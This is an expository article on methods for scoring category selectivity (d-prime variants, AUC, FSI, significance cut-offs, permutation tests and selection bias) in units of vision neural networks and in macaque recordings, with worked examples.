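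The mistake would be hard to notice from the scores alone. The networks apply *layer normalisation* after each ReLU, which shifts and rescales a layer's activations to each image to a standard mean and spread. This keeps typical variances moderate, so even the literal formula would produce plausible numbers. But variance across images still differs between units, and the literal formula would favour units with small activations.

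The paper's main finding about categories probably holds even if the scores were computed without the square root. The smoothness loss ignores the overall size of the weights, so two neighbours could have the same pattern of weights at different scales, respond to the same images, and still get very different scores without the root. That would make the maps of the topographic networks rougher, and Lu and colleagues found them smooth. The assignment of units to categories is also fairly safe, since a change of scale affects a unit's three scores equally. Omitting the root could still change the assignment when two scores are close. For unit A, it narrows the gap between the absolute scores for faces and places, which are 1.20 and 1.03 with the root and 1.43 and 1.33 without it.

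### From d-prime to AUC

Another argument for the average-variance version connects d′ to the AUC and, unlike the argument from a shared standard deviation, does not require equal variances. The AUC is the probability that a random target image activates the unit more than a random comparison image, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that neither group tends to produce higher activations, and 1.0 means that every target image activates the unit more than every comparison image.

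AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic), which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves from high to low. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn target image has a higher activation than a randomly drawn comparison image. Landy's proof shows this by cutting the area into thin horizontal strips, one for each position of the cut-off. A strip's height is the share of target images whose activation lies right at the cut-off, and its width is the share of comparison images that fall below it. The strip's area is therefore the chance of drawing a target image with that activation and a comparison image with a lower one. Adding up the strips covers every possible activation of the target image. The proof doesn't assume that the activations follow bell curves.

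With bell curves, the probability has a simple formula. Call the activation to a random target image X, with mean m₁ and variance s₁², and the activation to a random comparison image Y, with mean m₀ and variance s₀². The target image wins when X − Y is above zero. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, its mean is m₁ − m₀, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. So

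AUC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²))

where Φ is the reverse of the z function and converts a position on the standard bell curve into the proportion of the curve below it. The sum of the variances is twice their average, so the square root in this formula is √2 times the denominator of the average-variance d′. Therefore

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

For unit A, 1.20/√2 is about 0.85, and Φ(0.85) is 0.80. If the unit's activations are roughly normal, a random face activates it more than a random place or tool about 80% of the time.

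The derivation adds the two variances because each draw contributes its own variation to the difference, so both belong in the denominator with equal weight, even when one is much larger. The other versions of d′ convert correctly only when the variances are equal. For unit A, the same formula gives 0.82 with the count-weighted score and 0.87 with the comparison-only score.

*Dissociation of Attentional State and Behavioral Outcome Using Local Field Potentials* gives the same conversion in different notation and reports that a d′ of 0.3, about the largest in its data, corresponds to an AUC of 0.58. The paper weights the variances by trial counts, so its conversion is exact only when the variances or the counts are equal, but the error would be tiny at scores this low.

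### When the variances differ

When the variances are equal, d′ determines the whole ROC curve. Swets describes d′ as implying normal distributions of equal variance and, if both axes are in z-scores, a straight ROC line with a slope of 1. The slope is 1 because moving the cut-off up by one standard deviation of the noise also moves it up by one standard deviation of the signal. Landy shows that when the variances are unequal, the line is still straight, but its slope is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the signal. In Landy's example, the signal's standard deviation is three times the noise's, so the slope is 1/3. For unit A, the slope is 0.63.

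A single number can't describe both a line's height and its slope. The next table shows unit A as an observer that answers "face" whenever its activation exceeds a cut-off, assuming both groups' activations are normally distributed. The last column gives the hit rate predicted from the false-alarm rate, a d′ of 1.20 and equal variances.

| Cut-off | False alarms | Hits | z(H) − z(F) | Predicted hits |
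|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 84% | 1.00 | 88% |
| 1.5 | 21% | 69% | 1.29 | 66% |
| 2.0 | 5.7% | 50% | 1.58 | 35% |
| 2.5 | 0.9% | 31% | 1.87 | 12% |

Unit A does slightly worse than predicted when the cut-off is low and much better when it is high. At a cut-off of 2.5, it catches 31% of the faces with fewer than 1% false alarms, compared with the 12% expected from its d′. The fourth column shows d′ from the textbook formula, which now varies with the cut-off. With the cut-off at the comparison mean (1.0), it equals the version of d′ that divides by the target standard deviation. With the cut-off at the target mean (2.0), it equals the version that divides by the comparison standard deviation. The two single-group scores therefore both describe unit A correctly, but at different cut-offs.

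Psychologists have argued for decades about which number to report in this situation. Simpson and Fitter argued for the average-variance form in 1973. According to *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions*, they favored it because it gives the AUC, which is the accuracy of an observer who sees two stimuli, one of each kind, and picks the one with the stronger evidence.

When the variances differ, the best strategy is to compute how much more likely each stimulus's evidence is under one distribution than under the other, rather than to pick the stronger one. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* therefore proposes a Bayes-optimal index. This index is the d′ at which two normal distributions with equal variances would give the same error rate as the lowest that any decision rule could achieve for a single stimulus. For one-dimensional normal distributions,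 the average-variance index is never higher than the average-of-standard-deviations index, which is never higher than the Bayes-optimal one. For unit A the three values are 1.20, 1.23 and 1.30. The average-variance index can be nearly 30% below the Bayes-optimal index when the means are far apart and the spreads are very unequal. The average-of-standard-deviations index is closer, and matches the Bayes-optimal index when the means are far enough apart.

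The objection is sound for measuring what an ideal observer could learn from a unit, but less persuasive for measuring whether the unit responds more to a category. Two bell curves with different spreads cross twice, so the best rule has two cut-offs. For unit A, the rule would classify an image as a face if the activation is above 1.65 or below −0.98, because an extremely low activation is more likely to come from the more variable group. It would be odd to count those low activations as part of a preference for faces. The Bayes-optimal index also has no sign, and it is above zero even when the two means are identical, as long as the spreads differ. Each class score in the readout multiplies the unit's activation by one weight, so a higher activation can only push that score in one direction, and the network can't apply the two-cut-off rule at that step. The average-variance form is therefore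 the better default for finding units that respond more to a category, even though it throws away some information.

### What the ReLU does to the variances

Unequal variances are common in classifiers because the ReLU tends to make a unit's variance rise with its mean. In the unit whose d′ fell from 2 to 1.56 after the ReLU, most activations to faces are positive and pass through unchanged, so they stay spread out. About 84% of its activations to other images are negative and become zero. The two variances are equal before the ReLU, but afterwards the variance for faces is 11 times the variance for other images.

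All five denominators give this unit a d′ of 2.0 before the ReLU, but they give five different scores after it (again assuming 500 target and 1,000 comparison images for the count-weighted denominator).

| Denominator | d′ before the ReLU | d′ after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the average variance | 2.00 | 1.56 |
| Average of the two standard deviations | 2.00 | 1.77 |
| Square root of the variance weighted by image counts | 2.00 | 1.84 |
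| Comparison standard deviation only | 2.00 | 3.82 |
| Target standard deviation only | 2.00 | 1.15 |

Two researchers could score the same unit on the same images, both dividing the difference in means by a standard deviation, and one could report 1.15 while the other reported 3.82.

The activations are no longer normal after the ReLU, so Φ(d′/√2) only approximates the AUC. The approximation is still good here, giving 0.87 when the actual AUC is 0.88. The comparison-only score would give an AUC above 0.99.

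The effect is smaller if a unit's activations are mostly positive for both groups, because the ReLU then has little to cut off, and larger if the unit is nearly always off. Unequal variances also arise in perception, for a different reason. Landy notes that the smallest difference people can detect in brightness, weight or loudness grows roughly in proportion to the intensity, possibly because the noise also grows. Landy also suggests the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, as a reasonable model of how many times a neuron fires. Neuroscientists who use d′ therefore also face unequal variances, and the equal-variance model was already an idealisation when they adopted it.

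The ReLU tends to shrink the comparison variance, but mixing comparison categories increases it, because differences between the categories' means add to the variance. The increase is tiny for unit A. For unit B, which responds equally to faces and tools but less to places, it makes the comparison variance five times the target variance. A unit's two variances can therefore be similar just because the two effects cancel.

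Mixing also changes the shape of the distribution. Unit B's comparison activations have one peak around 1.0 for places and another around 3.0 for tools, with little in between. Its d′ of 1.15 for faces converts to an AUC of 0.79, but its actual AUC is 0.75 if its activations are normal within each category. The AUC against a mixed group is the average of the AUCs against its parts, weighted by their share of the images, and Unit B has an AUC of 0.50 against tools and almost 1.00 against places.

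### What to check and report

The formula, including the square root, is the most important thing to report, because the word "pooled" doesn't specify which formula was used. Readers also need to know whether the activations come from before or after the ReLU, and before or after any normalisation.

The ratio of the target variance to the comparison variance takes one extra line of code to compute. It is 2.5 for unit A, 11 for the unit in the ReLU example and 0.2 for unit B. If one variance is no more than twice the other, the average-variance score and the average-of-standard-deviations score differ by less than 2%, so the choice between them hardly matters. Plotting the ratio against d′ for the whole layer is useful because it can reveal extreme values among the highest-scoring units, even when the typical ratio is moderate.

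A ratio close to 1 doesn't show that the activations are normal, so the next step is to look at histograms for some of the units the analysis relies on, with a separate colour for each comparison category. A tall bar at zero or a second peak is usually obvious. Landy describes a good precedent for this approach, in which Newsome and colleagues recorded neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the macaque brain, made a histogram of spike counts for each stimulus, and applied signal detection theory to the measured distributions without assuming a shape for them.

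The AUC does the same job for a network, and it is cheap enough to compute for every unit. There is no need to compare all 500,000 pairs of images. The experimenter ranks a unit's 1,500 activations from lowest to highest, gives tied activations their average rank, and adds up the ranks of the target images. With R for that sum, n₁ for the number of target images and n₀ for the number of comparison images,

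AUC = (R − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2) / (n₁ × n₀)

The formula √2 × z(AUC) converts the AUC to the same scale as d′, and equals the average-variance d′ if the activations are normal. It gives 1.20 for unit A, 1.67 for the unit in the ReLU example (d′ 1.56) and 0.95 for unit B (d′ 1.15). A large gap between the converted AUC and d′ means that d′ partly reflects the shape of the distributions. For that unit, the AUC is the safer guide to how often a target image produces a higher activation than a non-target image.

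## Deciding which units count as selective

Every version of d′ puts units on a continuous scale, so listing "face-selective units" requires a cut-off that isn't part of the formula. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* classifies macaque recording sites with a face d′ above 1 as face units and all others as non-face units. In the anterior inferotemporal cortex, this gave 122 face units and 41 non-face units. The study also calculated a d′ for illusory faces at the same sites, comparing objects that happen to look like faces with matched objects that don't. The face units averaged 0.53 and the non-face units 0.30, so on average the non-face units had a weaker version of the same preference.

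### Cut-offs in use

Shi and colleagues used a much lower cut-off, a peak d′ of 0.2, for cells in two macaque face patches. About 55% of the 310 responsive cells in one patch and 52% of the 153 in the other reached it. This cut-off is less lax than it looks, because they calculated d′ separately for every millisecond, and a cell's response in a single millisecond is very noisy, which keeps d′ low. They then averaged d′ over 20-millisecond windows and took the highest average between 80 and 140 milliseconds after the image appeared. If the variance were all noise, and independent from one millisecond to the next, a d′ of 0.2 would become about 0.9 for responses added up over the full 20 milliseconds (0.2 × √20). Taking the highest average, however, inflates d′, because it favours windows in which d′ is high by chance.

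The 0.2 cut-off has no direct counterpart in networks, because a network unit has one activation per image. It would also be a poor cut-off for recordings scored in the ordinary way. Vinken and colleagues found a mean face d′ of 0.15 across only 11 sites in the primary visual cortex, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.34, so several of those sites probably scored above 0.2.

Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, used the highest cut-off, keeping an electrode only if its d′ exceeded 1.5 in every session. Their d′ compares the signal after an image appears with the signal in the 100 milliseconds before, so it measures whether an electrode responds to images rather than whether it prefers a category. An electrode that responded equally to all 100 of their categories could easily pass. They chose 1.5 because almost no scores exceeded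 it in recordings known to contain no signal.

Other researchers fix the number of units in advance. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the top 1% of units for each contrast. This makes regions easy to compare because they are all about the same size, but it would select 1% of the units even in a layer where no unit had a preference.

### Where 0.65 comes from

One published cut-off for network units is a d′ of 0.65. It seems to come from Aparicio, Issa and DiCarlo (2016), *Neurophysiological Organization of the Middle Face Patch in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, which *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* cites for d′. Earlier researchers had counted a cell as face-selective if its mean response to faces was at least twice its mean response to objects. This is the same as a face selectivity index (FSI), the difference between the two means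 divided by their sum, of at least 1/3. Aparicio and colleagues looked for the equivalent d′ in their macaque recordings. Sites with an FSI of about 1/3 had a range of d′ scores, with a median of 0.65. Of the 424 sites above 0.65, 422 had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero.

So a d′ of 0.65 corresponds to "twice as large" on average for one set of recordings. This may not hold for a network, because d′, unlike the FSI, depends on the spread of the activations. Unit A responds exactly twice as strongly to faces as to other images (2.0 against 1.0), but its d′ is 1.20. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* avoided the conversion by applying the FSI cut-off of 1/3 directly to network units.

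A second difficulty is that Aparicio and colleagues took the variance over single presentations, so it includes trial-to-trial noise, which a deterministic network doesn't have. They warn that this makes their scores lower than those of studies that first average the responses to each image. If noise made up half of a site's variance, removing it would raise a d′ of 0.65 to 0.92, and 0.92 would be the fairer cut-off for a network.

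Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied the d-prime cut-off of 0.65 unchanged to a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. The cut-off selected at most 3% of single units in the layers they tested. When they first summarised each channel by its mean, maximum or root of summed squares, the same cut-off selected up to 35% of channels. A percentage of "selective units" therefore means little unless the researcher also says whether they scored single units or channel summaries, and how they computed any summaries.

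### Size and significance

Another approach is to keep the units whose preference is statistically significant. This is also a cut-off on d′, but the cut-off changes with the number of images.

The usual test is the t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from having a limited sample. If s is the combined standard deviation, and there are n₁ target and n₀ comparison images, the standard error is s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀). Since d′ is the difference divided by s,

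t ≈ d′ × √(n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀))

This is exact if the groups are the same size, or if d′ uses the count-weighted denominator (with variances that divide by n − 1). Otherwise it is an approximation, usually a good one.

With 500 target and 1,000 comparison images, the square root is 18.3, so a d′ of 0.2 gives a t of about 3.7. A unit with no preference would produce a value that far from zero about three times in 10,000. Yet the preference is slight, because with normally distributed activations, a random target image would activate the unit more than a random comparison image only 56% of the time. With 20 images in each group, the square root is 3.2, so a d′ of 0.65 gives a t of only about 2.1, which barely passes a 5% test. This preference is larger, with the target image producing the higher activation in 68% of random pairs, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

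The conversion also works backwards, giving the lowest d′ that could meet a published significance criterion. Three recent studies required a unit to respond more to its preferred category than to every other category, with a separate t-test for each comparison. They are Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*; Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*; and *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, which matched its threshold to the one for its brain scans. The last column of the table assumes two-sided tests.

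| Study | Images per category | Criterion in each comparison | Lowest d′ that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Wang | 72 | p < 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Janini and Cichy | 150 | p < 0.001 | 0.38 |
| *Category selectivity observed in the human brain* | 288 | t > 7 | 0.58 |

The first two criteria look very different but require almost the same d′, because Janini and Cichy had twice as many images. With 20 images per category, p < 0.001 would require a d′ of 1.13. With 5,000, it would require only 0.07, and many units that respond barely more to the category than to other images would count as selective.

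AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for body-selective units by comparing responses to body parts and objects. The 309 units they found had a d′ of only 0.21, although the difference was highly significant (t = 26.4). The t is so high because the test's sample is the 309 units, not the images. It is good evidence that the units generally respond more to body parts than to objects, but not that any of them separates the two well. As a group, the units responded about as much to faces as to bodies. Their responses across ten types of stimulus did not correlate significantly with those of the human body area, and AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to the low d′.

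### How far chance can move a score

A unit with no preference will still have a measured d′ slightly different from zero, because d′ is measured on a limited sample of images. The typical error is √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), the same quantity as in the t-test. The next table applies this error to a layer of 10,000 units with no preferences.

| | 500 target, 1,000 comparison | 20 target, 20 comparison |
|---|---|---|
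| Typical error in d′ | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Average d′, ignoring the sign | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Units above 0.2 | about 1 | about 2,700 |
| Units above 0.65 | 0 | about 230 |

The second row shows the bias from taking absolute values, as in the formula that Lu and colleagues print. Signed errors average out to zero across a layer, but absolute errors can't, so a layer whose units have no preferences appears to have some. With Lu and colleagues' 500 and 1,000 images, the bias is 0.04, too small to matter for their maps. With 20 images in each set, it is 0.25, larger than the d′ of AlKhamissi and colleagues' body units. Taking absolute values also doubles the number of units above each cut-off. The bias shrinks for units with a clear preference, because chance rarely reverses the sign of their d′.

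All of this assumes that the images are independent, and often they aren't. Lu and colleagues' 500 face photographs show only ten people. In the extreme case where every photograph of the same person gave the same activation, the 500 photographs would provide only as much information as ten. If the images within each of the 20 place and tool classes also gave identical activations, the typical error would be 0.39 instead of 0.05. The actual error is presumably between these two values, and closer to 0.05 for units whose activation varies a lot between photographs of the same person.

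### Thousands of tests at once

A one-sided test at the 5% level wrongly selects 5% of the units that have no preference. That risk may be acceptable when testing one unit, but in a layer of 10,000 units with no preference, it produces about 500 "face-selective" units, which is enough to make a figure look convincing.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 10,000 units must then reach p < 0.000005, which keeps the chance of even one false selection below 5%. A unit needs a d′ of only about 0.24 to pass when the two groups contain 500 and 1,000 images, but about 1.6 when each contains 20. With groups that small, the correction would also reject most units with real preferences.

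A common compromise is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false selections among the units selected. The standard procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest. For a 5% rate among 10,000 units, it compares the lowest with 0.05 × 1/10,000, the second with 0.05 × 2/10,000, and so on. It finds the last p-value below its limit, then selects the unit with that p-value and every unit before it.

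Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 units have strong preferences and the rest have none. An uncorrected 5% test selects the 1,000 along with about 450 of the others, so 31% of the selected units are false positives. The false discovery procedure uses a p-value cutoff of about 0.005 and selects about 47 false positives, or 4.5% of its list.

*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* applies the procedure to each comparison between two categories, then keeps the units that pass every comparison. *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* applies it once to all the units in a network, using 50 faces and 50 places, and reports the share of face-selective units in each layer. The 5% applies to the whole list of selected units, though, and the false selections can be concentrated in one layer. If the network in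 the example had a second layer of 10,000 units without preferences, the joint procedure would select about 26 of them, all falsely. A researcher who wants to compare layers should correct each one separately, or at least not draw strong conclusions from small percentages.

### Shuffling the category labels

The t-test assumes that activations follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor description of a unit that is usually zero after the ReLU. A permutation test doesn't require this. The experimenter randomly reassigns the category labels among the images and recalculates every unit's d′. The shuffled "faces" are a random mixture of faces, places and tools, so any preference for them is due to chance. Repeating this many times shows how high d′ can get by chance for these activations.

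To get a cut-off that allows for the number of units, the experimenter records only the highest score in the layer from each shuffle:

```
for s in range(1000):
    shuffled   = random_order(labels)        # one order for all units
    highest[s] = max(dprime(acts, shuffled, target="face"))
cutoff = percentile(highest, 95)
```

Only 5% of the shuffles produce any unit above this cut-off. A thousand shuffles are enough. Calculating a p-value for each unit and applying the Bonferroni correction would need at least 200,000, because the lowest p-value a permutation test can give is about one divided by the number of shuffles. When the images come in groups, such as 50 photographs of one person, the experimenter should keep each group's labels together when shuffling. Anthes and colleagues apply the same logic to recordings without signal, using real noise in place of shuffled labels.

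The shuffle must use the same order for every unit, so that each image's row of activations stays intact and the correlations between units are preserved. These correlations can be strong, because neighbouring units in one channel share a kernel and receive input from overlapping parts of the image. If that kernel happens to match something in the test faces, units at dozens of positions may all count as selective, although they are closer to one finding than to dozens of independent ones.

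*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* counted each of the 43,264 positions in a convolutional layer as a separate unit, because units with the same kernel seemed to differ in selectivity. In 100 randomly initialised networks, an average of 250 units responded more to faces at p < 0.001. Chance would yield an average of about 22 whether or not the units were correlated, so correlation doesn't explain the excess. But the count had a standard deviation of 63 across networks, compared with about 16 if the units were independent. Shared kernels are an obvious reason for the larger spread, though whether they are the only one can't be determined from the counts alone. It therefore helps to report the number of channels the selected units come from as well as the number of units.

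### Why the best units score lower the second time

The highest d′ scores in a layer are partly due to chance in which images were used, so the selected units' average drops on new images. If a layer had 10,000 units with no category preference and was tested with 20 images per group, the top 1% of units would average a d′ above 0.8. On 40 new images, the same 100 units would average about zero.

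Some units in real layers do have category preferences, so their scores drop only part of the way to zero when they are retested on new images. Suppose the units' true scores follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 20 images per group, the chance error is also about 0.3, and a unit that first scores 1.0 will score 0.47 on average in the retest. With 500 images in one group and 1,000 in the other, it will average 0.97. Large image sets therefore make selection bias fairly harmless for d′, provided that the images are independent.

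Measuring the selected units on held-out images removes this bias. Issa and DiCarlo (2012) similarly split their recording sites in *Precedence of the Eye Region in Neural Processing of Faces*, using half to locate a face patch and the other half to measure its selectivity.

The second measurement should include each unit's d′ score as well as whether it passes the cut-off. A unit whose true d′ equals the cut-off will fail about half the time on new images, however many are used, so failing once doesn't show that the unit has no preference.

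### Two studies that retested their units

Lu and Wang tested whether learning about language changes category selectivity. They further trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to predict each image's class and a numerical summary of its caption. Its accuracy stayed at 76.1%. They then split a localiser with 144 images per category in half, selected units with the first half, and ran all further analyses on the second. A face-selective unit had to respond more to faces than to bodies, places, words and scrambled images, with p < 0.05 for each comparison. These are the shares of units they selected in the last convolutional layer, where 1% is roughly 1,000 units in a standard ResNet-50.

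| Preferred category | Original network | Language-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.01% | 7.01% |
| Bodies | 1.27% | 5.34% |
| Words | 1.23% | 6.32% |
| Places | 0.80% | 3.09% |

The tests were not corrected for the number of units, but requiring a unit to respond more strongly to one category than to each of the others prevents many of the false positives that a correction would. A unit with no preferences would pass as face-selective less than once in 1,000 times. False positives are more likely for a unit that responds equally to two categories and less to the rest. It easily passes the comparisons with the other categories, so only the comparison between those two depends on chance, and it has a 2.5% chance of passing as selective for each. The number of selected units of this kind depends on how common such ties are.

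Lu and Wang say that the held-out images confirmed the selectivity, but they don't report how many individual units passed again. Their percentages are for the first half of the images. The language-trained network had more selective units than the original, but on the second half its units had weaker preferences than the original's, as measured by a ratio like the FSI. Counting the units would not have shown that difference in strength.

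Testing units on held-out images from the same localiser can show whether they were selected by chance, but not whether they prefer the localiser's style, because the held-out images share that style. Janini and Cichy addressed this by retesting units on different localisers. They examined eight ResNet-50 networks trained without labels. Candidate face units had to respond more to faces than to objects and more to faces than to scenes, with p < 0.001 for each comparison. Candidate scene units had to meet the equivalent standard. The retest used two other image sets, one in colour on white backgrounds and the other in black and white on scrambled backgrounds. Together, these sets included categories that were not used to select the units, such as bodies and written symbols.

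In the last convolutional stage, the candidates passed the retest in all eight networks. On average, 3.6% of units there were face-selective and 3.2% were scene-selective. Earlier stages and an untrained network also had candidates, but these failed the retest. They were probably responding to something that distinguished the faces or scenes in the first image set and was missing from the others. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a unit without preferences would meet the first criterion only about once in 50,000 times.

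Janini and Cichy retested the candidates as a group. They put each unit's responses on a common scale, averaged them over all the candidates, and tested whether the average was higher for the preferred category than for every other category. A group can pass this test even if a sizeable minority of its units have lost their preference. The 3.6% figure counts every unit in the group that passed, so the share that would pass individually could be lower. That share could be checked by using the recorded activations to calculate d′ for every candidate on each of the two new image sets.

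## How d-prime compares with other selectivity measures

Researchers also use several other scores to find selective units, and these can rank the same units very differently. As an invented example, suppose an experimenter records two units' activations for 500 faces and 1,000 other images. Unit C has an activation of 10 for 50 of the faces and 0 for the remaining 450 and for all the other images. Unit D's activations follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.4, centered on 10.5 for faces and 10.0 for the other images.

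Unit C's activations to faces have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 9, so its d′ is 1.0/√4.5 = 0.47. Unit D's d′ is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. With the cut-off of 0.65 from macaque recordings, D would count as face-selective and C would not, even though C responds only to faces.

### Ratios of mean responses

The FSI gives the opposite result. Written out, it is

FSI = (face mean − non-face mean) / (face mean + non-face mean)

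and runs from −1 to 1 as long as neither mean is negative. Unit C scores 1.00, the maximum, and unit D scores 0.5/20.5 = 0.02. Any unit that is silent for every non-face scores 1.00, even if it responds weakly to just one face out of 500.

The FSI and d′ have the same numerator, which makes it easy to convert one into the other:

d′ = FSI × (face mean + non-face mean) / standard deviation

The factor that multiplies the FSI is 3.6 for unit A, 0.47 for unit C and 51 for unit D. If it were the same for every unit in a layer, d-prime and the FSI would rank the units identically. Their rankings differ most for units that are rarely active, like C, and units that are always active at a steady level, like D.

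Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, use a similar ratio for networks with many trained classes. Their class selectivity index is

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

where μ_max is the unit's highest mean activation to any class and μ_−max is its mean activation across all the other classes. In convolutional layers, they first average each channel over its positions. The index is 0 if a unit responds equally to every class, on average, and 1 if it responds to only one.

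Because the preferred class is whichever has the highest mean activation in the data, the index can't be negative, and chance alone pushes it above zero. Take a unit with no class preference whose activations have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, the highest class mean would be about 1.46, and the index would be about 0.19. With 1,000 images for each of ten classes, the index would be about 0.03. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021), which adapts the index to units that prefer certain distances from the camera, calculates its expected value for random responses and uses that as a baseline.

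A unit can also have a high index when a second class has almost the same mean. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, calculated the index for units in AlexNet, trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. In the last feature layer, it averaged 0.848 for a unit's highest class and 0.831 for its second highest. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. Averaging over the 999 other classes hides a strong response to any one of them, just as grouping places with tools partly hid unit B's response to tools in its d′.

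A different limitation, which Morcos and colleagues point out, is that a unit carrying a little information about every class would have a low index. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, a measure of how much a unit's activation reveals about the class. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) acknowledges the same limitation but uses the index anyway, mainly because it is differentiable, so a training objective can raise or lower it directly. Differentiability is a good reason to prefer the index to measures based on rank order, which change in jumps, but less of a reason to prefer it to d′, which is also differentiable wherever its denominator isn't zero.

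### t-values, ranks and AUC

Some maps of topographic networks show t-values instead of d′. Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, trained vision and language networks to give neighbouring units similar weights, and mapped the vision networks' category preferences with

t = (target mean − comparison mean) / √(target variance/n₁ + comparison variance/n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of target and comparison images. If the two groups each contain n images, t is exactly d′ × √(n/2), and a map of t looks the same as a map of d′ with a different scale. If the groups differ in size, the smaller group's variance has more influence on t. This can change the order of units. With 500 faces and 1,000 other images, unit A has a slightly higher d′ than unit B (1.20 against 1.15), but its t is lower (20.4 against 23.9), because more of unit A's variance is in the smaller group.

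Like p-values, t depends on the number of images, so it isn't comparable between studies that used different image sets. Cohen's d, also common in this literature, doesn't have this problem, but the name can refer to either of two formulas. *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders* (2021) uses it for the average-variance d′, and *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which looks for emotion-sensitive neurons in a vision-language model, uses it for the version that weights the variances by image counts.

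The *rank-sum test* and the AUC both use the sum of the target images' ranks, which the test compares with what chance would produce. For a fixed set of images without ties, they therefore put units in the same order. The AUC also gives an effect size that readers can interpret. It is 0.55 for unit C, because a random face ranks above a random other image 10% of the time and ties with it 90% of the time, and 0.81 for unit D. The test hardly separates the two units, since both pass at p < 0.001.

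Because the AUC uses ranks, it is robust to extreme values, which can lower d′ even when they are responses to faces. If one of the 50 faces raised unit C's activation to 200 instead of 10, its d′ would fall from 0.47 to 0.21 because the variance grows faster than the mean, while its AUC would stay at 0.55. The drawback of ranks is that once every face activates a unit more than any non-face image does, the AUC is 1.0 however wide the gap becomes, whereas d′ keeps rising.

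### Precision among the most activating images

Researchers often describe a unit by looking at the images that activate it most. According to Gale and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues turned this into a score in 2015. For each unit, they took the 60 images with the highest activations and asked people what the decisive parts of those images had in common. If 50 of the 60 showed a lamp, the unit had a *precision* of 83% for lamps. They counted units with a precision above 75% as object detectors.

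Among their top 50 images, unit C has a precision of 100% and unit D about 90%. Precision depends heavily on how many images are counted. Among the top 150, unit C's precision drops to about 54%, because only 50 images activate it and the other 100 are chosen arbitrarily from those that don't. Unit D's precision drops only to about 82%. Precision also depends on the share of target images in the test set. A unit with no preference would have a precision of about 33% here, but 0.1% if the target were one of 1,000 equally common classes.

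*Average precision* does not require choosing a number of top images. It is the mean of the precision values at each target item in the whole ranking. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses it to find units in language models that respond to sentences about a given concept. Average precision is about 0.69 for unit D and 0.40 for unit C, if all the images that leave C silent are tied in the ranking.

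| | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 0.47 | 1.25 |
| t | 7.5 | 22.8 |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Average precision | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Precision, top 150 images | 54% | 82% |
| Precision, top 50 images | 100% | 90% |
| FSI | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The class selectivity index equals the FSI for both units if unit D responds equally to places and tools. Unit C scores higher than unit D only on the ratios and on precision among a small number of top images. The other scores all depend on the 450 faces that unit C does not respond to.

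### Baselines and negative activations

Unit D's low FSI comes from its high baseline. An experimenter could lower its bias by 8, so that its activations averaged 2.5 for faces and 2.0 for other images, and then adjust the next layer's biases to compensate. The network's outputs would stay the same because unit D's activations would all still be above zero, where the ReLU doesn't alter them. But unit D's FSI would rise from 0.02 to 0.11. Its d′, t, AUC and precision would not change, because subtracting the same amount from every activation preserves the differences between images and their order.

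The baseline is less arbitrary for a unit that often outputs zero, because a zero activation after a ReLU adds nothing to the next layer's weighted sums. Unit C's FSI of 1.00 therefore means that the unit sends a signal onward only when the image is a face. Ratio indices come from neurophysiology, where a neuron's firing rate has a natural zero for a similar reason.

The ratios fail when activations can be negative, as they can before a ReLU. If a unit's mean is 0.5 for faces and −0.3 for other images, its FSI is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If both means are 0.2 lower, their difference is unchanged, but the FSI is 0.8/(−0.2) = −4, which wrongly suggests that the unit prefers non-faces. If both are only 0.1 lower, the denominator is zero and the FSI is undefined.

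Researchers have modified the formula in different ways. Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties*, measured responses relative to a unit's activation for a blank image, which can make the means negative even after a ReLU. They set the FSI to 1 if the face mean was above this baseline and the object mean below it, and to −1 in the reverse case. This rule doesn't cover units whose means are both below the baseline. If a unit's mean is −3 for faces and −1 for objects, the formula gives 0.5, above the cut-off of 1/3, although the unit responds less to faces. Code that follows this rule should check for such units separately.

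*Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* takes absolute values before computing the ratio, because some nonlinearities can output negative values. This keeps the index between 0 and 1, but a unit with a mean of 2 for one range of distances and −2 for all the others would score 0. d′ doesn't need any of these adjustments.

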